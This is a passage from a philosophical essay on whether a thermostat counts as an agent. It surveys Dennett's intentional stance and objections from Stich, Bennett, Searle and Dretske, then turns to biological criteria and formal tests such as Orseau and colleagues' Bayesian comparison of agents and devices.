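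Dennett then imagined improving the device by adding an eye that could recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that somebody could tell it how cold it was. It would also know some geography, so if it learned it was in Winnipeg in December, it could conclude that it was probably in a cold place. It could also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

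To do all this, the device needs a much more complicated interior, and each improvement rules out some other jobs it could have done. A mechanism that looks for shivering people and shops for fuel would be useless for controlling a train. Eventually the device would suit hardly any setting except a heated room. At that point, Dennett said, it has beliefs about heat and about this very room, partly because nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work.

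The surroundings also come to constrain the device. If someone moved the simple thermostat to a water tank, its mechanism would work exactly as before, but the improved version would register the change and go into a different state. Dennett credited McCarthy with comparing this to codebreaking, where a longer coded text is less likely to fit two unrelated solutions.

Dennett found "no magic moment" in this series of improvements when real belief begins. A thermostat's representation of the world is minimally demanding, a household robot's would be more demanding, and a person's is very demanding. But he wrote that these differences, though only of degree, are so great that we learn very little about how a human being works inside from understanding a simple intentional system.

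Sotala's view that agents can be more or less strategic fits this picture fairly well, but Dennett's scale concerns how specific a system's beliefs are, not how strategic it is. Shopping around for fuel probably takes planning, but recognising shivering people does not, so a device with superb senses and a single switch could have rich beliefs and no foresight. A gradual change can also lead to a large difference, just as midnight is clearly night even though nobody can name the minute when evening ends. Sotala's critic could accept that there is no magic moment and still keep the word "agent" for systems a long way up the scale. The philosophers Jonathan Bennett and John Searle resisted starting the scale as low as a thermostat.

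### What the Martians miss

An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without attributing beliefs to it, and perhaps a cleverer observer could do the same with us. Robert Nozick raised this difficulty with Dennett. Suppose Martians arrive who find people as simple as good engineers find thermostats. They can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of subatomic particles, including the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average days from now. They never need to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone. It might seem to follow that people are believers only in the eyes of observers no cleverer than they are.

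Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact motions of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. If he had moved his fingers differently or used other words, or if somebody else had placed the order, the market would have carried on in the same way. If the Martians don't see that all these motions would have been the same order, they have missed a real pattern.

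Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking her husband whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and telling him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn on the way, including a near-collision five miles from the house, so the human's success looks like magic to it.

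Dennett pointed out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who bets against a human is already treating that human as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. Dennett thought this showed that intelligent beings who communicate and make predictions cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves, or towards others if they want to learn what those others know.

By 1981 Dennett's position was firmer than it had been ten years earlier. He held that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. A true believer, in his sense, is a system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" by adopting the stance. A thermostat easily meets the first condition but barely meets the second, since there is little to predict except whether the heater will come on. Dennett treated whether the brain contains an inner state for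 each belief as a separate question. He thought some version of this idea would prove correct, but he did not think it was obvious.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than listing every item, even if nobody has thought of it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, discusses this idea in connection with recent theories of how the brain learns about its surroundings.

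Describing a square picture of 10,000 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 10,000 bits. If the picture consists of ten equal vertical stripes, alternately black and white, one sentence describes it completely. If someone then flips 100 dots at random, listing the exceptions takes 1,400 bits, 14 for the position of each, and the sentence about stripes adds a few hundred more. The total is still much shorter than the full list. Someone in a hurry could leave out the exceptions and still be right about 99% of the dots.

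Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires is like stating a pattern without listing its exceptions. The description is sometimes wrong about what people do, but it is far shorter than a description of all their particles. Observers may reasonably differ over how many mistakes to accept for the sake of simplicity. Dennett also allowed that two rival accounts of someone's beliefs might be about equally good, and better than any others.

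A thermostat's behaviour also has a real pattern. "It keeps the room near 20 degrees" summarises a whole winter of readings, but the three-line rule is nearly as short and more exact. The pattern is real, so people aren't making up the thermostat's "goal", but that doesn't mean they need to mention it. Nobody has anything like a three-line rule for a person, so the stance is far more useful for people. Several researchers have tried to make this kind of comparison mathematical.

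### Does the stance presuppose strategy?

The intentional stance presupposes rationality, which is different from strategy. In 1971 Dennett wrote that by rationality he meant "nothing more than optimal design relative to a goal", together with constraints such as the rules of chess. What is rational also depends on the information the system has. A thermostat meets this standard trivially. It has one goal, one temperature reading and a switch with two positions, so it only has to turn the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too hot.

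Someone who uses the intentional stance to predict that a clam will stay shut reasons that a clam in danger had better not open, but the clam itself need not reason at all. Dennett made a similar point about a mouse. We can say the mouse believes that it had better not go left if there is a cat on the left, or say only that it has a rule of avoiding the side where it sees a cat. Both descriptions give the same prediction, so a successful prediction from the intentional stance doesn't show whether a system compares possible futures or merely follows a rule that usually has good results.

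Ascribing foresight to a thermostat can even make the predictions worse. Suppose the room is at 20.4 degrees with the heater running. On McCarthy's description, the thermostat believes that the room is OK and so leaves the switch alone, which is what happens. An agent with the same goal and a little foresight would see that the room was about to get too hot and turn off the heater now.

The intentional stance can take account of strategy where a system has it. When Dennett discussed how to predict the chess computer, he said that his answer might depend on whether the machine had information about his weaknesses, such as his inability to see four moves ahead. He would then be predicting a machine that was taking his limits into account. So an intentional system may be strategic in the strongest sense, or it may only correct errors. Sotala's critic could therefore consistently accept the intentional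 stance towards fragments of a mind and deny that they are strategic. Sotala, in turn, could not show that a fragment plans just by showing that the stance can be used to predict its behaviour.

It is also easy to make the thermostat behave irrationally, as the example of the cooler wired in place of the heater showed. Dennett's rule is to ascribe to a system belief in the relevant truths that its experience has made available. Few facts could be more relevant to a thermostat than that closing the switch now makes the room colder, so the stance wrongly predicts that the thermostat will open the switch.

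One could rescue the prediction by saying the thermostat is stuck with a false belief about what its switch does. But only someone who already knew the rule by which the device works would know the belief was stuck, and that person would really be predicting from the design stance. Dennett expected people to resort to the design stance when a system falls too far short of rationality. He thought scientists should move towards it anyway, because explanations in terms of beliefs and desires take intelligence for granted and leave what he called a little man hidden in the theory.

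### Stich's objection

People are not perfectly rational either, and the philosopher Stephen Stich thought this was a devastating problem for Dennett. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper from the early 1980s that he later reprinted, Stich (2011) argued that Dennett's idealised notion of belief cannot replace the ordinary one. An ideally rational system has no contradictory beliefs and believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which is not true of anyone.

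Stich described an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a slip when calculating the setting by hand because the computer was down, or he may have forgotten to allow for the gravity of a nearby asteroid, even though he could see it. Both are normal explanations that mention beliefs, but it makes no sense to say that an ideally rational agent miscalculated or forgot. Desires raise a similar problem. A man who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives may still want the chocolate bar at the checkout, and may buy it and eat it.

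Dennett claimed that when somebody does something unexpected, we first revise our view of what they know or want, and only later question their rationality. Stich's counterexample was a neighbourhood boy who gives him two cents too little change at a lemonade stand. Stich would assume that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

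Dennett had also relied on the claim that evolution makes creatures reasonably rational. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that falls ill after eating something and then avoids everything that looks similar may acquire many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may still outlive its less cautious relatives.

Stich found two accounts of people who contradict themselves in Dennett's writings, and complained that Dennett never settled on either. According to one, such people can't be coherently described in terms of beliefs, so observers must fall back on the design stance. "True Believers" makes the milder claim that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about exactly what such a person believes. That may be plausible for people who deceive themselves, but it is much less plausible for what Stich called familiar shortcomings.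 He saw nothing incoherent in saying that a man has miscalculated the balance in his checking account.

The other answer is to allow for error. Dennett agreed that people predict their neighbours partly from what they have learned about how others tend to go wrong, not from pure concepts alone, but he insisted that this knowledge rests on a more basic framework of rationality. He was reluctant to write any particular amount of error into the definition of belief. He compared doing so to adding a rule to chess that a game with up to *k* illegal moves is still legal.

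Making allowances seems the better answer, since people actually do this and it agrees with Dennett's advice to start from perfect rationality and revise downward. But the more a predictor relies on facts about how a certain kind of system goes wrong, the less the prediction depends on the assumption of rationality.

Stich thought that we measure others against ourselves and not against an ideal. We find it easy to ascribe beliefs to people who make the kinds of mistakes we make, and hard when someone's reasoning is very unlike ours. On that account, a thermostat would presumably be a poor candidate for belief, because it doesn't draw the conclusions that people may draw when they believe a room is cold, such as that they should put on a jumper or that the pipes might freeze.

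By Dennett's standard of rationality, a working thermostat therefore has a better record than an astronaut, but only because it has far fewer opportunities to make mistakes. It does no sums and has nothing to remember, so it can't make the mistakes an astronaut might make when planning a voyage, such as forgetting an asteroid or getting a sum wrong.

### Shah's objection: new situations

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post about Dennett, recommends that AI safety researchers ask how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system's behaviour, given what they know about the system, instead of debating whether it "really is" an agent. It also denies that there is an observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent. This is closer to what Dennett wrote in 1971 than to "True Believers", where he called it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer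 but not for a cleverer one.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that he accepted the intentional stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency, but didn't think it could support arguments about the dangers of AI. These arguments typically predict that a system will behave in a new and disastrous way once deployed, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. Shah asked why, if "it is an agent" means only that people have predicted the system well by using the stance in situations they have observed, anyone should expect those predictions to hold in a situation as different as one that ends in human extinction. He wanted further evidence, such as details of the system's mechanism, extrapolations from measured trends, or an analysis of what kinds of behaviour the system is inclined to learn.

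Another participant answered that "reliably predictable" could mean that a model of the system's beliefs and desires must predict its behaviour in new situations too, not just in those already observed. Such a model would have to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, so building it would require assumptions about how the system thinks and learns. The participant regarded these as additions to the stance, which would still define what people mean by "agent".

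Shah and the participant agreed on the main point, that a good fit with past behaviour isn't enough without some further fact about how the system works. Dennett made a related point in 1971, that an intentional prediction doesn't assume any particular design, so its success cannot confirm one.

A thermostat's record over a whole winter fits both "it wants the room at 20 degrees and will do whatever brings that about" and "it closes a switch at 19.5 degrees and opens it at 20.5". The two descriptions give different predictions only when something unusual happens, such as somebody wiring in a cooler. Ordinary winter data therefore can't show which description to trust, but inspecting the switch can.

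## Arguments that a thermostat is not an agent

An old wall thermostat has one switch, which responds to one temperature. Jonathan Bennett thought this was enough to show that the device has no beliefs or desires. John Searle and Fred Dretske also denied, for different reasons, that a thermostat believes things as people do. These arguments concern belief and desire, so they bear on whether a thermostat is an agent only if an agent must have beliefs and desires. Someone who holds the weak reading can reject that requirement and call a thermostat an agent even if it has no beliefs. Dennett can't reply this way, because he was defending the claim that the thermostat has beliefs.

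### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, granted that a thermostat shows in miniature how beliefs and desires explain behaviour. It "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it warmer, and closes the switch. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that sells a Coke for two nickels, and compared its state after the first nickel to a desire for the second. Bennett objected that, unlike the thermostat, this machine does nothing to get what it supposedly wants, so the supposed desire explains none of its behaviour.

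He still thought it was false that a thermostat has beliefs and desires:

1. Chemical explanations of behaviour go deeper than explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, and can be more precise, so there has to be some reason for using beliefs and desires at all.
2. The reason is that they bring together pieces of behaviour that no single mechanism covers. A system that gives them no such work to do doesn't have them.
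3. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does.
4. So a thermostat has no beliefs or desires.

Bennett called the second premise the unity condition. An animal looking for food satisfies it. The animal may run, climb, dig, swim or keep still, and it may be responding to any of several smells, sounds or sights. Each episode has its own physiological explanation, but the episodes have only one thing in common, which is that the animal did something likely to get it food. Someone who notices this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow, even if they have never seen it chase one. With a thermostat, "it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 °F" covers the same events as "its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F", and the second description is complete without mentioning a goal.

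Bennett made the condition more exact by distinguishing two ways of grouping an animal's sensory inputs and two ways of grouping its movements. Inputs may share a physical feature, such as a particular smell, or only the fact that each is evidence of available food. Movements may use the same muscles in much the same way, or share only a likely result. If one rule linking a single physical kind of input to a single physical kind of movement covers all the behaviour, that rule is a better explanation than any that appeals to beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) gives the example of an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same kind of rule covers a thermostat's behaviour, so the rule is again the better explanation.

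Dennett's side would have to reject the second premise, and it isn't clear how firmly Dennett himself rejected it. His example of the stockbroker, whose order could have taken many physical forms, makes the same point about patterns that a physical description leaves out. He had also written that finding a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against a more elaborate one in terms of beliefs. Bennett complained that Dennett never turned this into a rule about when the intentional stance is legitimate. He thought such a rule would have kept Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

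Dennett could answer that the condition is a matter of degree. Bennett agreed that talk of beliefs is fine where thousands of mechanisms are at work, and only so-so for many cases between that and a single mechanism. But he pointed out that some things don't meet a condition to any degree. This seems right, since a man with no hair isn't slightly hairy. Bennett's test is whether there is a single mechanism, so it doesn't matter that many thermostat owners have never heard of bimetallic strips.

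Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would deny beliefs to a creature that had only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that such a creature passes if it makes the same movement in response to many different kinds of clue. If only one kind of stimulus produces the movement, and always does, there is no strong reason to think that the creature has beliefs. The thermostat that Dennett imagined, which detects shivering people and spoken complaints, might therefore pass too, even if all it could do was turn on a boiler.

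The unity condition requires variety, either in the means a system uses or in the clues it responds to, but not planning. A heating system might have a dozen separate built-in rules, such as closing the blinds at dusk, starting a fan when hot air collects near the ceiling, and lighting the boiler. If all that the rules have in common is that they tend to keep people warm, the system begins to satisfy the condition, although it never predicts anything. Bennett also imagined "frozen" animals with a vast stock of inborn ways of getting food and no ability to learn. They would do well until their surroundings changed, and then they would keep making the same mistakes until they died. He was willing to bet that no such animals exist, but he thought that beliefs and desires would explain their behaviour.

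Bennett did add that the variety must not be a coincidence. Suppose that Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and they all happen to have the same system of local government. We would have no grounds to predict that he will hate the next city with that system. Likewise, "it wants food" explains what an animal does only if something accounts for its having so many ways of getting food. The explanation could be evolution, the animal's own learning, or a designer who meant it to get food. Bennett therefore did not object to the thermostat on the grounds that it was made in a factory.

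Bennett also had a test for whether an animal is strategic in the stronger sense. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want the others to *believe* that a leopard is nearby, or it might just want them to climb a tree. If it cries only when climbing would help, the simpler explanation, that it wants them to climb, is enough. If it also cries when the others are already in trees, we could still say that it wants them to be in a tree and stay there. To credit it with a thought about beliefs, we would need it to cry in many situations that have nothing in common except that the others could use the information about the leopard, in whatever way suited them. Bennett doubted that any nonhuman animal would ever meet this standard, though plenty would meet the unity condition.

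### Searle and McCarthy

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. With good enough rules, he could write answers that looked like a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. Some people replied that the whole system, rules and scrap paper included, understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle thought that by this standard his stomach might understand things, since one can also describe it as processing information. He gave McCarthy's remark about thermostats as an example of where such thinking leads.

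His main argument against McCarthy is short:

1. The study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines do not.
2. A theory that denies one of these facts is false.
3. McCarthy's theory denies that thermostats lack beliefs.
4. So McCarthy's theory is false.

Searle said he was asserting this without argument. McCarthy and Dennett reject the first premise, at least about thermostats, so the argument won't persuade them. The second premise is also doubtful. People once thought it was obvious that whales were fish, and zoologists were right to overrule them. But a word becomes useless if it is applied too broadly, and Searle made a similar point in a second argument. If thermostats have beliefs, he wrote, then "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI can no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

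In a draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy said that he had never meant that all machines have beliefs, and that telephones and light switches do not. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when they are the best way to express what somebody knows about it, as they sometimes are with thermostats. For example, a child can learn that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The remark that Searle quoted was about thermostats and machines "capable of problem solving performance", a condition that telephones do not seem to meet.

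McCarthy can thus say that he still draws the distinction, but between thermostats and light switches. Searle would presumably have found this unsatisfying, because he wanted to know what sets people apart from thermostats. For Dennett, that difference is only one of degree, though a very large one. Whether this answers Searle's question depends on whether one expected a difference of kind, and Searle's only support for expecting one is his list of obvious facts.

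Searle also insisted that the difference between minds and other things must be intrinsic, or anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds. Dennett had partly accepted this by 1981, when he wrote that how well the intentional stance works is an objective matter. They still disagreed about whether its working well is enough for a thing to have beliefs. Searle thought that beliefs must be capable of being strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and a thermostat's states plainly can't be any of these. It's not obvious that a dog could meet all of these conditions either, but Searle was happy to ascribe mental states to dogs, partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because their bodies are made of the same stuff as ours. The first reason is close to Bennett's, and it rules out the thermostat, because an engineer can make sense of its behaviour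 without mentioning mental states.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on whether a system is strategic. He would deny that running a chess program is enough to understand chess, however many moves ahead the program looks, because he thought that understanding depends on having causal powers like those of a brain. Someone who denies that a thermostat is an agent because it can't plan should therefore be careful about using his argument, which treats a planning program and a thermostat the same way.

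### Where a sensor gets its job

According to Searle, people talk about tools as if they understood things because tools extend our own purposes. Fred Dretske developed a more exact version of this idea in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). *Building Belief* (Stich 1990) explains how it works. One state *indicates* another if the first would not occur without the second, as smoke indicates fire. A state *represents* whatever it has the job of indicating. The metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature because it bends as the temperature changes. Dretske counts the strip as a representation because it also has the job of indicating the temperature, but the thermostat's designer gave it that job.

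Dretske's contrasting case is a rat that can get food by pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. A state in the rat's brain, C, indicates that the light is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar. As the rat learns, C comes to cause the pressing *because* it indicates that the light is on, which is when pressing produces food. C acquires this role without anyone assigning it. According to Stich, Dretske regards such a state as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one.

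Dretske distinguishes what triggers a movement from what explains why that trigger produces that movement. A fall in temperature triggers the thermostat's switch. The cold turns the heater on, rather than ringing a bell, because an engineer who knew how the thermostat's strip responds to temperature connected it to the heater. For a rat's behaviour, the corresponding explanation lies in the rat's own history. Dretske's key premise is that a belief must help to explain behaviour through what it indicates to the system that has it. The thermostat's strip fails this test, because what it indicates mattered only to the engineer.

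Dennett rejects the contrast between jobs that people assign and jobs that arise naturally. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a vending machine built to take American quarters that is moved to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. He said that whether accepting a quarter there counts as a mistake depends on what the machine's owners want from it. He thought that our own states get their content in a similar way, from what natural selection favored them for. Bennett replied that we can often tell when an animal is mistaken without knowing anything about evolution. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and sometimes a bit of windblown bark. If it also catches flies in other ways and ignores bark everywhere else, it probably wants flies and mistook the bark for one.

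When a lamp heats a thermostat's sensor, we can say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is warm, or that it rightly believes the sensor is warm. Nothing else it does helps us choose, so we can settle the matter only by appealing to what its owner wants. This supports Dretske, but it depends more on how little the thermostat does than on who built it.

Learned jobs have a different problem. Stich pointed out that the rat's state C indicates many things besides the light, including that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will now produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that the city's power grid is working. Nobody would say that C is *about* the power grid, but Stich couldn't see how to choose between the light and the food. He raised a related difficulty about birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Where a species that looks the same, the viceroy,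 also lives, the bird's inner state indicates "monarch or viceroy", and elsewhere it indicates "monarch". If viceroys gradually become rarer across a region, there is no principled place to draw the line between where the state indicates one and where it indicates the other. The thermostat does better than the rat here, because we can ask its designer what the strip is for.

Dretske requires learning but not foresight. The rat with two levers meets this requirement even though it doesn't plan, because learning connected one of its inner states to a movement. A thermostat that learned by trial and error that one of its switches warms the room would presumably meet it too. A purely inborn reflex would not, however useful. Bennett thought this requirement excludes too much, and that either learning or evolution can justify explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

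### Bacteria and thermostats

Some biologists and philosophers of biology start with single cells. In "Defining Agency" (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for an agent. It must have *individuality*, meaning that it distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity, without relying on an observer to draw the boundary. There must be an *asymmetry* between it and its surroundings, meaning that it actively adjusts how the two interact and doesn't merely undergo what happens. And it must regulate this interaction according to *norms* of its own, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself. Barandiaran and his colleagues argued that even very simple cells can meet all three conditions.

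The philosopher Tyler Burge reached a compatible conclusion in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009). He held that agency appears in evolution before perception or belief, and well before planning. In his view, even a paramecium, a single-celled creature, acts when it swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. He defined action as coordinated, functioning behaviour by a whole individual rather than a process in one of its parts, so a spider acts when it walks but not when it digests. The norms in his title are standards, such as getting food, that this behaviour can meet or fall short of whether or not the creature or anyone else has any idea of them.

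The gut bacterium *E. coli* is a fair comparison for a thermostat because the way it navigates is almost as simple. It swims more or less straight for about a second, then tumbles briefly and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with what it was a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often while conditions are improving. It therefore drifts towards food without steering or making predictions.

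| Criterion | *E. coli* | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings | People decide whether the heater or the wiring counts as part of it |
| Asymmetry | Uses its own energy to swim, and adjusts how often it turns | Turns the heater on and off, so it arguably qualifies if the heater counts as part of it |
| Norms of its own | Starves if it regulates its movement badly enough | Takes its standard from the dial, and comes to no harm in a cold room |
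| Action by a whole individual (Burge) | Swims as a whole cell, and swimming serves its needs | Has no needs for the heating to serve |

The thermostat does worst on norms. A thermostat whose battery failed below 5 °C would have something at stake, because it would have to keep the room warm to keep working. But it still couldn't make or repair any of its parts, and it would be odd if a worse battery were enough to make a device an agent. A bacterium's norms also do less to guide it than one might expect. Julius Adler showed in the 1960s that *E. coli* will swim towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because they fit the same receptors as ones it can. Heat from a lamp can trigger the wrong response in a thermostat in much the same way, though the bacterium's mistake can harm the bacterium itself, while the thermostat's is bad only for the people in the room.

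Someone on Dennett's side might accept all these facts and ask why an agent has to maintain itself. Self-maintenance looks like a mark of life, and life and agency could be different things. This seems to be the central disagreement, and the heating controller with a weather forecast, described earlier, illustrates it. The controller plans, so it is strategic in the weaker sense, but it fails the biological criteria for the same reasons as the thermostat. A bacterium meets those criteria even though it can't compare anything with the future. Anyone who accepts them therefore has to give up the claim that agents must be strategic. They also have little reason to call the parts of a mind agents, because a habit doesn't maintain itself as a cell does, and Burge assigns actions to whole individuals.

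The biological criteria also disagree with Bennett's. *E. coli* has several kinds of receptor, but they feed into one short chain of reactions that controls how often the cell tumbles. This looks much like a single mechanism, so the bacterium would probably rank near the bottom of Bennett's scale, close to the thermostat.

### Appraising what matters

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a definition of agents for engineering purposes that also excludes the thermostat. The paper is mainly about AI assistants that accompany a person all day and have to decide for themselves when to speak up. In its example, an assistant notices a serious warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first, but if the messages had said that a child was on the way to hospital,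 they should have come first instead. Nothing in the signals fixes the order, so the assistant has to judge what matters at that moment.

Ferreira requires five things of an agent: a standing commitment to some goal, perception of its situation, appraisal of the situation's significance, selection of behaviour within constraints, and feedback that revises its later behaviour. A system that entirely lacks any of these is not an agent, however capable it is. In his formal version, each commitment relevant to the situation has a degree of readiness, λ, and can lead to behaviour only when λ exceeds a threshold, ϑ. Both depend on the circumstances. For instance, the threshold generally rises when acting would be risky or intrusive and falls in an emergency.

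A thermostat also acts when something crosses a threshold, but according to Ferreira it doesn't appraise anything. Its threshold is fixed, and its wiring determines its response, so it doesn't choose among possible behaviours. A reading of 19.4 °C turns on the heater whether a baby is asleep in the room or the family is away for a month. Ferreira does grant that a thermostat, like many of the systems he counts as agents, has a minimal mandate, his term for a record of what a system may do on someone's behalf. A person who sets the dial gives the thermostat a task that they can change or cancel. He therefore calls it a *delegated system* but not a delegated agent.

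Dennett's side could say that the thermostat does appraise its situation, though very crudely, because it treats a temperature below 19.5 degrees as important and 20 degrees as unimportant. A modern thermostat with a motion sensor is harder to classify, since it may heat the house to 20 degrees when people are home and 16 when they are out. Ferreira would call this a rule, because it sorts situations into categories that somebody chose in advance, whereas appraisal weighs the context as a whole. But designers could keep adding rules, for sleeping babies, open windows and the price of gas, and he doesn't say at what point a large enough set of rules becomes appraisal. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that systems above his minimum behave differently from those just below it.

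Ferreira's minimum comes closer to requiring strategy than the other arguments. In his formal definition, appraisal includes estimating what each available behaviour would lead to, and the system then selects the permitted behaviour with the highest expected value. Taken literally, that is planning in the weaker sense. However, he lists evaluating alternatives before acting as only one of several classes of behaviour, and he allows appraisal to be only partly present. An animal that weighs hunger against danger by a fixed formula, without predicting anything, might therefore still qualify as an agent.

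## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

Philosophers have mostly argued about the thermostat from examples, and someone who reacts differently to the examples has little reason to change their mind. Since 2018, several groups of researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have proposed definitions precise enough to apply by calculation or experiment. These definitions give different results for the thermostat, partly because some depend only on what a device does, while others depend on how it works inside or on what it would do if its actions had different effects.

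### Weighing a rule against a goal

We can describe a system as a *device*, by giving a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent*, by naming a goal and working out which outputs would serve it. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treat these descriptions as rival explanations of the same history of inputs and outputs, and compare them using Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities given evidence. They leave out Dennett's design stance, so a thermostat's switching rule counts as a device description.

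An observer starts with a long list of possible rules and a long list of possible goals, and gives each item a weight, with simpler items getting more. The observer then works out how probable each item made the system's outputs. A rule that predicted every output keeps its weight, and one that made the outputs very unlikely loses nearly all of it. The probability that the system is an agent is the goals' share of the remaining weight.

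In symbols, let x be the system's inputs and y its outputs. Let w be the starting weight of a rule d or a goal g. Then:

- score of the rules: M_d = the sum, over all rules d, of w_d × P(y | x, d)
- score of the goals: M_g = the sum, over all goals g, of w_g × P(y | x, g)
- P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The last line assumes that the observer began with even odds. To find P(y | x, g), the observer works out the best action for goal g at each step and assumes that an agent usually, but not always, takes it. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of the description in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

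They put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" are about equally simple. They give no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose each description takes 20 bits, each predicts every movement of the switch for a winter, and no other description on either list scores nearly as high. Both scores are 2^−20, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 2^−20 / (2^−20 + 2^−20) = 0.5. A second winter leaves it at 0.5, because both descriptions still predict equally well.

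Now suppose the goal can be stated in 17 bits. Three bits fewer make its weight 2³ = 8 times as large, and the probability rises to 8/(8 + 1) = 8/9, or about 0.89. If the rule had been three bits shorter instead, the probability would have fallen to 1/9. The length of a description depends on the language, and a programming language with a built-in command for "keep this near that" would shorten the description of the goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge as well as the system's behaviour.

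An unusual event can distinguish the rule from the goal, even when a second winter of observation can't. Suppose each description allows a 1% chance of error at each step, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. At 19.4 degrees, the thermostat closes its switch. The probability of this is 0.99 under the rule and 0.01 under the goal, if the observer assumes that an agent would know about the cooler. This one observation lowers the probability of agency from 0.5 to 0.01.

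### A triangle among balloons

The experiments in "Agents and Devices" used a small triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter could send the triangle along any path. A rule could depend only on the kind of square ahead of the triangle (one of six) and the direction of its last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there were 4^24 possible rules, more than 100 trillion. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

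The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probability. A lower score is better, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
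| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changed course partway from one balloon to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1 for the straight path. The 66-step path shows that a system can pursue a goal rather badly and still count as an agent, because no simple rule would have brought it to the balloon either.

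Two of the other verdicts depend on what the observer put on the lists. The triangle that changed course scored 30.3 because the observer allowed for agents that switch goals. With only fixed-goal agents allowed, it scored 92.1, and the device explanation was much better. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say the triangle that turned at walls wants to avoid them, but the list did not include that goal. Adding "avoid walls" as a fifth entry might have made the gap much smaller. They did not check whether people would sort the paths the same way, though they suggest it as a next step.

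### A Go program that only reacts

The most interesting example in "Agents and Devices" is AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that takes a position in the board game Go and proposes a move. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, normally searched through possible continuations before it moved, but the policy network could play at a high level without the search. On its own, the network is as reactive as a thermostat. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Orseau and colleagues conclude that a system can strongly invite the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive.

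The Go network may simply have learned which moves tend to work in which positions, much as the rat with two levers learned which lever to press. Good moves would still look like strategy in the strongest sense, chosen in light of what the opponent will do. Training might have taught the network to look ahead somewhat, but a record of its moves wouldn't show this. So anyone who adopts the test as a definition of agency has to give up the requirement that agents plan.

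A defender of the strong reading can instead reject the test as a definition, arguing that it measures how much effort an observer saves by attributing a goal to the network, and that this has little to do with how the network picks its moves. That seems a fair reply, but it also means that they can't use the network's good play as evidence that it plans.

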